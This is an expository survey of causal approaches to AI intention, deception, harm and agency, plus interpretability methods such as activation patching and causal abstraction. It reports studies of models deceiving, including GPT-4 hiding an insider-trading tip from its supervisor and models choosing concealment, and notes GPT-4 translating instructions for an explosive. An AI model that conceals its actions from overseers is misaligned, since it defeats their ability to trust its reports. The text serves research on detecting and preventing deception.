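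In the signalling game, suppose the target is certain not to attack a weak signaller. The honest policy then earns 3 points whatever the signaller's type, which is more than 2.9, so a weak signaller that defends intends to prevent an attack. A strong signaller does not have this intention, because the target would not have attacked it anyway, and guaranteeing that it isn't attacked leaves the honest policy at 2.8, still below 2.9.

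Whether an outcome counts as intended can depend on how the model divides events into variables. In one version of the trolley problem, a person diverts a runaway trolley onto a side track, where hitting a man will stop it before it kills five others. The person intends the collision but not the man's death if the model has a separate variable for each, but intends the death if one variable covers both. The definition also leaves out side effects that are almost certain. Under this definition, someone who blows up a plane for the insurance money does not intend to kill the passengers. The legal scholar Hal Ashton argues that a definition for algorithms should cover such cases as indirect intent.

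### Testing GPT-4's intentions

Nobody can read an AI system's beliefs and utilities directly, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural test, in which an observer guarantees an outcome and checks whether the system's behaviour changes. They prove that the test agrees with the first definition if the system acts optimally under every intervention and departs from its alternative policy only when it strictly gains by doing so.

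They apply the test to the agent that learned to run to the right instead of seeking the coin. When researchers put the coin directly in front of it, it still ran to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. An agent trained with coins in many places changed course, so it did intend to get the coin.

Ward and colleagues tested GPT-4 by adding a sentence to the prompt that guaranteed the outcome. When a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told the user to call for help and not self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was on the way, it recommended aspirin. By the test, GPT-4 gave its first answer with the intention of getting the user medical help. In another case, GPT-4 had the goal of making a user say "banana". It stopped hinting once the user had said the word, but continued if the user said "apple" instead.

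The test went wrong in a third case. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named C-4, or that the name made it give more weight to harmlessness. Either way, the added sentence was supposed only to guarantee the outcome, but it also changed how GPT-4 assessed the request. The same could be true in the ambulance case, and each demonstration is a single conversation, so these results are illustrations rather than measurements.

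### From intention to deception

Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues defined deception for causal games in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023). As Sahbane and colleagues restate the definition, agent S deceives agent T about a proposition if

1. S intentionally causes T's decision,
2. T believes the proposition and it is false, and
3. S does not believe it.

Belief also has a behavioural definition. An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed the proposition to be true, and would have acted differently had it observed the proposition to be false.

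When a weak signaller defends, the target doesn't attack. The target would act the same way if it had seen that the signaller was strong, but would attack if it had seen that the signaller was weak. The target therefore falsely believes that the signaller is strong. The signaller would defend whether it observed that it was strong or weak, so it does not count as believing that it is strong. The signaller also intends to prevent the attack, so it deceives the target. The third condition does not require the signaller to believe that it is weak, so an agent that is indifferent to the truth can also deceive.

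Suppose one payoff changes, so that a weak signaller also gets the extra point for defending. The equilibrium policies can stay the same, so a record of every action would look the same in both games. The target also still has a false belief whenever the signaller is weak. But the signaller now earns 3 points by always defending, while the honest policy would earn only 2.9 even with a guarantee against attack. The signaller defends because defending is itself rewarded, so it does not deceive the target.

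Sahbane and colleagues used the definition to train small agents not to deceive. One method, a path-specific objective, cut the path from the signaller's action to the target's decision. The other, shielding, tested each improved policy for deception and rejected any that failed. Both produced an honest signaller in the first game. In a second game, the target had to guess a number, and the signaller could earn points only by influencing that guess. The signaller usually gained most from a correct guess, but occasionally gained more from a particular wrong one. With the path cut, it learned nothing, while shielding led to the best honest policy. Shielding required checking every possible setting and starting from a safe policy, which would be difficult outside such small games.

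### Harm as a comparison with what would have happened

A doctor or a program can harm someone without meaning to. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, compare a person's actual utility with what it would have been under a default action, such as no treatment:

harm = E[max(0, U under the default − actual U) | what happened]

Their example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Two treatments have the same recovery rate but fail in different ways.

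| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cures | 60% | 80% |
| Otherwise | Has no effect | Kills |
| Patients who recover | 80% | 80% |
| Recover, but would have died untreated | 30% | 40% |
| Die, but would have recovered untreated | 0% | 10% |

An agent that maximises recovery is indifferent between the two treatments. Richens and colleagues subtract λ times the harm, so the agent prefers treatment 1 for any positive λ. The trial results alone could not justify that choice. Recovery rates of 80% with treatment and 50% without it could occur if the treatment harmed anywhere from 0 to 20% of patients, so the doctor has to know how each treatment works.

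Richens and colleagues also applied the method to the antipsychotic aripiprazole, using a dose-response model fitted to trial data. The dose with the greatest average benefit was 19.3 mg a day, and a penalty of λ = 100 lowered the chosen dose to 17.3 mg. A dose somewhat below 19.3 mg could reduce expected harm by 90% while reducing the benefit by only 2%. These figures depend on the assumption that the same hidden factors would have affected a patient at any dose, which the trials could not confirm.

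Avoiding harm differs from avoiding risk. In another example, an assistant manages Alice's $80 investment and can scale it up or down, cancel it, or make a trade that is certain to add $10 to her return. An assistant that penalises variance never makes the $10 trade and may cancel the investment instead, while one that penalises harm never lowers her expected return.

### Why a fixed penalty can fail

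Richens and colleagues prove that no factual objective, meaning one that depends only on the circumstances, the action and the outcome, is safe in every environment. This includes an objective that avoids counterfactuals by penalising deaths after treatment 2 more heavily. The theorem assumes that the agent has at least two actions besides the default, and that the user's preferences among them depend on the outcomes. Some change in how actions produce outcomes will then make the objective favour a needlessly harmful action, meaning one with an alternative that is at least as good on average and less harmful. Retraining the agent on the same objective in the new environment does not help.

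If the two treatments swapped mechanisms, treatment 1 would cure 80% of patients and kill the rest. Both recovery rates would stay at 80%, and the penalty on treatment 2 would still steer the agent to treatment 1, now the harmful one.

An agent that penalised harm directly would choose correctly only if it knew about the exchange, which it could not learn from recovery rates. Richens and colleagues assume that the agent knows the causal model. The theorem shows what a factual objective cannot express, but an agent with a better objective would still have to learn the mechanisms.

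### Harm that would have happened anyway

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) defines an event as harming someone if it causes an outcome that is worse for them than both the alternative and a default level of well-being. The test for causation holds some facts at their actual values. In one example, Batman dies of a heart attack a moment before a cannonball hits his body. Without the heart attack, the cannonball would have killed him, so simply comparing the two outcomes would show no harm. But the cannonball did not in fact kill him, and with that fact held fixed, he would have lived without the heart attack, so the heart attack counts as a cause of his death.

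Richens and colleagues handle such cases with path-specific harm. If Alice steals Bob's golf clubs just before Eve would have stolen them, they block the path from Alice's theft to Eve's decision and find that Alice harmed Bob directly. But this method requires someone to choose which paths to block. Suppose Alice instead shoots Bob to prevent Eve from torturing him to death. This case has the same causal structure as one in which Alice steals $1 from Bob and so prevents Eve from stealing $2, yet many people would call only the theft harmful. Richens and colleagues reply that direct and total harm are answers to different questions.

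Both sides also need a default to distinguish harming someone from failing to help. A customer who leaves no tip arguably harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters rely on tips, but not in a country where nobody expects a tip. Richens and colleagues use a default action, so an agent that takes it can never cause harm. Beckers and colleagues object that even the right action can cause harm by accident. They avoid this problem by using a default level of well-being instead, but Richens and colleagues note that the Beckers definition is too hard to compute except in simple models.

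The available actions matter too. Beckers and colleagues describe a self-driving car that steers into a fence, injuring its driver, to avoid a worse crash. If its only alternative was to do nothing, the car harmed the driver but prevented something worse. If it could also have alerted him, and he would have steered clear, preventing the worse crash does not justify the harm. Judgments of harm can also depend on whose causal model is used. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) defines harm relative to an AI system's internal causal model, which may differ from the real world.

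### What counts as an agent

The definitions of intention and deception apply only to agents. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent roughly as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. A dog that scratches at the door to get out would stop if scratching no longer worked, whereas an alarm clock would go on ringing even if it never woke anybody. The paper also gives an algorithm for finding agents from data, so analysts need not assume which parts of a system are agents. Whether a system counts as an agent may depend on how much time it has to adapt, since a trained program may not change until somebody retrains it.

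Later work measures degrees of goal-directedness. In 2024, Matt MacDermott and colleagues proposed measuring how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random. For a choice between two options, a system that always picks the better one scores 1 bit, one that picks it 80% of the time scores 0.28, and one that chooses at random scores 0. In 2025, Tom Everitt and colleagues examined how fully language models use their abilities to pursue a given goal. They tested each model on subtasks to estimate how well it could do on the whole task, then compared the estimate with its actual performance. Most models did worse than estimated, and motivational prompts made only a moderate difference.

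### Deceptive outputs and deceptive mechanisms

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, compares research on scheming AI with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. The ape researchers relied on anecdotes and unknowingly cued the animals. The paper finds similar weaknesses in studies of scheming, including missing control conditions and imprecise claims about what models want or know.

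Shkolnikov's framework, published in September 2026, sets out what evidence such studies need.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The model had already made a hidden choice | A sign of the choice before anyone asks about it |
| The model preferred the false answer | Its scores for the true and false answers before one is picked at random |
| It preferred the false answer because it misleads | A preference that changes with the advantage of misleading |
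| The deceptive strategy was its own | Proof that neither the prompt nor the training supplied it |

Shkolnikov tested these distinctions on two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. The models were told to choose one of ten numbers secretly, and when they later revealed it, their answers varied widely across runs. The text up to that point, and hence the model's state, was identical every time, so the models could not have been reporting different earlier choices. When the prompt stated a secret number, they gave it about 99.9% probability. In a test about an equipment log, random selection sometimes produced a false answer even though the model had scored the true one higher.

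The third test is close to Ward's definition of intention. Each model played a trader who had used an insider tip and had to answer a manager's question about it. The preference for concealment was 33 percentage points higher in Gemma and 13 points higher in Qwen when the manager did not already know about the tip. This is direct evidence that the chance to mislead someone affects the answer, but the size of the effect depended heavily on wording. It was 59 and 25 points with positively framed questions, but only 8 and 1 with negatively framed ones. A follow-up did not establish that the manager's beliefs were responsible.

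For the fourth claim, Shkolnikov compared a prompt that gave a goal and a motive for concealment with one that also described the tactic. Adding the tactic raised the preference for concealment by 48 points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen. The models did not simply derive the whole strategy from the goal, although they might in other situations.

Few existing studies meet many of these requirements. Programs that bluff at poker meet the third, because misrepresenting a hand raises their expected winnings. Studies that locate and change truth-related signals inside language models illustrate the kind of evidence the first requires. In a 2023 study by Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues, GPT-4 played an investment manager, traded on an insider tip and hid this from its supervisor. Shkolnikov objects that the prompt supplied the role and the pressure to perform, and that the study recorded randomly sampled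 answers instead of preferences. In at least one case, however, before giving its misleading report, GPT-4 wrote that it could not admit to the tip. That is better evidence of a motive than an explanation given afterwards, though written reasoning does not always reflect what produced an answer. Other researchers have trained models to deceive, which shows that such behaviour can persist but not that it arises by itself.

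According to Shkolnikov, no experiment has yet met the fourth requirement, and the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face did not meet it either. The evaluation gave OpenAI's agents their objective, and the surrounding software kept them working towards it.

The fourth requirement may be impossible to meet, since everything a language model does comes from its training and its input. Shkolnikov's definition of deceit allows the objective to come from outside the model, so a study can demonstrate deceit without meeting this requirement. Shkolnikov needs it to support the further claim that the model is an agent with its own objectives. An objective that a model learned in training and pursued under many different prompts could be just as dangerous as one that originated in the model.

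## Intervening inside a neural network to explain what it computes

Shkolnikov inferred the models' motives mainly from how their answers changed with the prompt. Researchers who have a model's weights can also look inside it. A neural network passes its input through layers of neurons, each holding a number called its activation. Researchers often interpret these numbers by training a probe, a small model that predicts some property of the input from the activations.

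A probe can find information that the network never uses. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a tiny network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. Its three hidden neurons hold x + y, x + y + z and z, and the output copies the middle one. A probe can read x + y perfectly from the first neuron, but changing that neuron has no effect on the output. Whether a network uses the information a probe finds is, in Pearl's terms, a question about doing rather than seeing.

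### Swapping activations between two runs

Inside a network, an experimenter can set any activation to any value. The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes activation patching as the main technique of this kind. It has four steps:

1. Run the network on one input, the source, and store the activations at a chosen location.
2. Start a second run on another input, the base.
3. When the second run reaches that location, replace its activations with the stored ones.
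4. Let the run continue, and compare the answer with the network's usual answer to the base.

The Berkeley formulas use the same technique, but analysts had to make assumptions to estimate the answer, whereas researchers studying a network can compute it directly.

Patching can show that a location affects the network's answer, but not what the activations there represent. Causal abstraction tests a specific hypothesis about what they represent. The researcher writes a simple algorithm as a causal model and matches each of its variables to a location in the network. The researcher then replaces a variable's value with the value it takes on another input, and does the same with the activations at the matching location. The algorithm explains the network if these swaps have the same effect on both outputs.

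Suppose the hypothesis is that a network adds three numbers, x, y and z, by first computing x + y, storing the result at location L, and then adding z. With a base input of 1, 2, 3 and a source input of 4, 5, 6, replacing the base's x + y with the source's in this algorithm gives 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. Copying the source's value at L into the network's run on the base should therefore change the network's answer from 6 to 12. If L held only x, the answer would be 4 + 2 + 3 = 9. If L held the total of all three numbers, the answer would be 15, and if the network ignored L, it would stay at 6.

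One swap is not enough to show that a location holds x + y, because a location holding y + z would also give 12 (1 + 5 + 6). Using 4, 5, 7 as the source distinguishes them, since a location holding x + y still gives 12 but one holding y + z gives 13. Geiger and colleagues therefore require the network and the algorithm to agree for every pair of inputs, which for one-digit numbers means a million swaps. In larger systems, researchers test a sample of swaps and report the share on which the two agree. They call this share interchange intervention accuracy, or swap accuracy for short.

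Networks often spread a variable over many neurons, and *Causal Abstraction* (2023) presents a general theory that also covers this case. For example, if s = x + y, neuron a might hold 2s + z and neuron b might hold s − 2z. Patching either neuron alone then changes both s and z. But (2a + b) / 5 equals s and (a − 2b) / 5 equals z, so a researcher can convert the activations into s and z, replace s, and convert them back. Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds such combinations automatically by adjusting a rotation of the activation space until swapping some of the rotated coordinates has the effect that the algorithm predicts.

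### How Alpaca compared prices

In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) extended DAS and applied it to Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter language model from that year. They gave Alpaca a price and told it to say yes only if the price fell between two amounts, such as 1.30 and 8.55 dollars. It answered correctly 85% of the time. They proposed four algorithms that Alpaca might be using. All four always give the right answer, so correct answers alone could not distinguish them.

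| Algorithm | What it works out on the way | Best swap accuracy | With a random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | Whether the price is above the lower limit | 90% | About 50% |
| Both boundaries | Whether it is above the lower limit, and whether it is below the upper one | 86% | About 50% |
| Midpoint | The middle of the range | 70% | About 60% |
| Range | Both limits, as a single item | 72% | About 60% |

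Suppose the base input gives a price of 3.50 dollars and a range from 1.30 to 8.55, while the source input gives a price of 2.00 dollars and a range from 4.00 to 9.00. Only the base price is above its lower limit. Under the left-boundary algorithm, swapping the source's result for that comparison into the base run should change the answer from yes to no.

Alpaca's activations fit the two boundary algorithms much better than the others. These two are compatible, since one tracks fewer of the comparisons. Swap accuracy could exceed Alpaca's own 85% because a swap sometimes corrected a mistake. On questions Alpaca had got wrong, swap accuracy for the algorithm that uses both boundaries was still 71%, which suggests Alpaca was using the same method and narrowly missing the right answer.

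A learned rotation might fit only the questions used to find it, so Wu and colleagues tested it on others. A rotation learned with the range from 5.49 to 8.49 dollars worked equally well with the range from 2.51 to 5.51 dollars. Swap accuracy was 83% when they put irrelevant text before the question, and also when Alpaca had to answer "True" or "False" instead of "Yes" or "No". When they applied the method to an untrained network with random weights, swap accuracy was at most 69%, about the same as always guessing the most common answer, and it was zero in all the transfer tests.

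Researchers have since used similar methods to look for the variables behind language models' arithmetic, factual recall, grammar and judgments of truth. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) cites work by Huang and colleagues in which locating such variables helped predict how models would perform on new versions of a task, such as prices in Turkish lira. A study from November 2026 still used Llama 3.1 8B, which is only slightly larger than Alpaca. The leading commercial models are far larger, so it is uncertain how well such findings apply to them.

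### When the map does the work

DAS uses a rotation, but the definition of causal abstraction allows more complicated maps between network and algorithm. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if any map is allowed, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves it, under fairly mild conditions. The main ones are that the network is large enough to match the algorithm's variables, that no layer loses information about the input, and that every layer can still lead to any output.

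The result is less surprising given how much such a map can compute. Because each layer's activations still determine the input, the map can recover the input, run the algorithm itself, and set activations that make the network produce the required answer. The researcher would then attribute to the network a computation that the map performed.

Sutter and colleagues showed that this can happen in practice. Their task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is Juana. The proposed algorithm checks the order of the names. With a complicated map, swap accuracy was about 100% even in language models with random weights, which cannot do the task. Linear maps fit almost perfectly only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's performance.

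Allowing only linear maps would avoid the theorem but could miss variables that networks store in other ways. For example, small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences store symbols in a way that no linear map can separate. As of 2025, Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no such case in a large pretrained language model. The evidence for linear maps therefore seems reasonable but depends on the kind of network.

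They accept that even a very contrived map shows how to control a network, and that the network implements the algorithm in this minimal sense. Their main reply is that a good explanation should also let us predict what the network will do with new inputs. For example, a child who uses a general idea of sameness to tell whether two shapes or two faces match should also be able to tell whether two arrows match. They compare the theorem on arbitrary maps with results such as Richens and Everitt's, which guarantee that a structure exists without showing how the system represents it.

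One of the 2025 experiments supports this reply. Sutter and colleagues tested a complicated map on sentences with names that were not in its training data, and swap accuracy was low. Alpaca's rotation passed several tests of this kind. Transfer tests therefore look like a better safeguard than a high score on the original task, although researchers still have to decide which new inputs a map should work on.

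### Swaps that succeed for the wrong reason

Patching combines activations from two inputs, so it can put a network into a state that it never enters in ordinary use. Suppose a network stores x + y twice, in neurons a and b. Neuron c holds a − b, which is always zero in ordinary use, and the output is b + c + z. For x = 1, y = 2 and z = 3, a and b are both 3 and the output is 6. Patching 9 into a makes c equal to 6, so the output becomes 3 + 6 + 3 = 12, as the addition algorithm predicts. But the patch affects the output only through c, which contributes nothing unless an experimenter makes a and b differ.

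Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues showed that patching can succeed through a dormant pathway of this kind and called the result an interpretability illusion. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that using such a pathway does not by itself make an explanation wrong, and disputed how common the problem is in practice. In the example, someone could control the answer through neuron a but would learn more from b about how the network normally adds.

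*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) showed that several kinds of intervention often produce unnatural states, though some of these are harmless. It proposed a training penalty that reduces the overall departure from natural states but doesn't target the harmful departures. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) added test cases in which researchers know which interventions are harmful, so they can measure how well a detector finds them.

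Linear maps can also connect two things that the network keeps separate, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues show in *Parasite Features* (2026). They trained a map to make the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb is singular or plural, as though English required "the man is" but "the woman are". No competent language model follows such a rule, but a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation gave strong control over the verb in the language model Pythia 1B.

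For example, a network might encode gender on one axis, with a man at −3 and a woman at +3, and control the verb on a second, where negative values lead to "is" and positive ones to "are". Any singular subject is at −1 on the second axis, so a sentence about a man is at (−3, −1) and one about a woman is at (3, −1). If the map treats the diagonal between the axes as a single feature, replacing the man's value on it with the woman's moves his sentence by (3, 3) to (0, 2), and the verb becomes "are". Gender now appears to control the verb, although the network never connects the two in ordinary use.

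That rule is too absurd to fool anyone. The other case, from Llama 3.1 8B, is more worrying because the explanation sounds plausible. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one from the units to the tens. If the model does the same, replacing its carry value with the value from 18 + 11, where nothing is carried, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations could not produce this change consistently, but the slightly more flexible map could.

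Sutter and colleagues then deleted the two dimensions that the map had found. The model still got 98.8% of additions right, compared with 99.1% before. This is strong evidence that the model hardly used those dimensions, but not proof, because networks can sometimes compensate for a deleted part. The same carry signal could also be linked to changes other than 10, which would make no sense if the map had found a real carry. Neither check requires new theory, and a claim based on swap accuracy alone is much weaker.

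### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Even without a flexible map, a network can have many explanations. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 exactly when its two inputs differ. One can build XOR from simpler steps in several ways, such as

(A or B) and not (A and B)

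(A and not B) or (B and not A)

The network was small enough to search exhaustively. The researchers first looked for circuits, parts of the network that do the whole task when everything else is removed, and found 85. Each circuit had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations, for a total of more than 45,000. The researchers then searched for places where the network might carry out two candidate algorithms. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in 159 ways altogether. Most of these explanations are incompatible, because they propose different steps or put the same steps in different places.

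Larger networks made the problem worse. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number, but only up to about four operations. Selecting for the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate.

Méloux and colleagues consider the reply that an explanation need not be unique if it predicts and controls behaviour. Physicists, for example, use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different things but make the same predictions. This is a fair answer for someone who wants to steer a model, but less adequate for finding out whether the model has a particular hidden mechanism, because an incompatible account may pass the same tests. All these networks were tiny, and the researchers accept that larger models might behave differently,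 but argue that somebody would have to show why the problem would not occur in them.

### A summary and its details in one model

Causal abstraction uses one causal model for the network, another for the algorithm and a map between them. Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues (2024) argue in *Factored Space Models* that the two models are kept separate because, when one variable is an exact function of others, generally no causal graph captures all the independences among them. This limit applies here because a variable in the algorithm, such as x + y, is an exact function of the activations that encode it.

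Their example is a mean. Let X be a list of numbers, Y their mean, and Z the mean plus some independent noise, like a reading from an imprecise instrument. If the list is 2, 4, 9, the mean is 5. Someone who knows that the mean is 5 learns nothing more about the reading from the list. Someone who knows the list can already work out the mean, so the reading adds nothing about it. In symbols,

X ⊥ Z | Y and Y ⊥ Z | X

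The natural graph is X → Y → Z, where X is the list, Y is the mean and Z is the reading. It captures the independence of X and Z given Y, because knowing Y closes the only path between them. But an arrow joins Y directly to Z, so the graph wrongly implies that the reading could still carry information about the mean once the list is known. No other graph can capture both independences, because Z would have to be unconnected to X and Y, and the reading depends on the mean. Probabilities can satisfy both independences while the reading still depends on the mean if some combinations of values are impossible, such as the list 2, 4, 9 with a mean of 6.

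A factored space model starts instead from independent factors, or sources of randomness, and treats every variable as a function of them. A variable's history is the smallest set of factors that determines it, given what is already known. If that knowledge links two factors, as when someone learns that two coins landed the same way up, any history that includes one must include the other. Two variables are structurally independent if their histories share no factors.

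In the example, the factors are the numbers on the list and the noise. Once the list is known, the mean is fixed, so its history is empty and cannot overlap with the history of the reading. The reading depends only on the noise once the mean is known, while the list still depends only on its own numbers, so their histories don't overlap either. The model therefore gives both independences while including both the list and its mean as variables.

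Garrabrant and colleagues prove that two variables are structurally independent exactly when they are statistically independent for every choice of probabilities for the factors. This excludes independence that holds only by coincidence. If someone tosses two fair coins, the result of the first is statistically independent of whether the two match. But the two variables are not structurally independent, because they share a factor, the first toss. If the second coin instead lands heads 51% of the time, a match is slightly more likely after heads on the first coin than after tails.

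The framework also includes ordinary causal graphs, since one can turn any such graph into a factored space model with the same independences. It could in principle describe a network's activations and the algorithm's variables in one model, instead of using two models and a map between them. Garrabrant and colleagues say they are interested in using it to interpret neural networks, but they do not develop this application.
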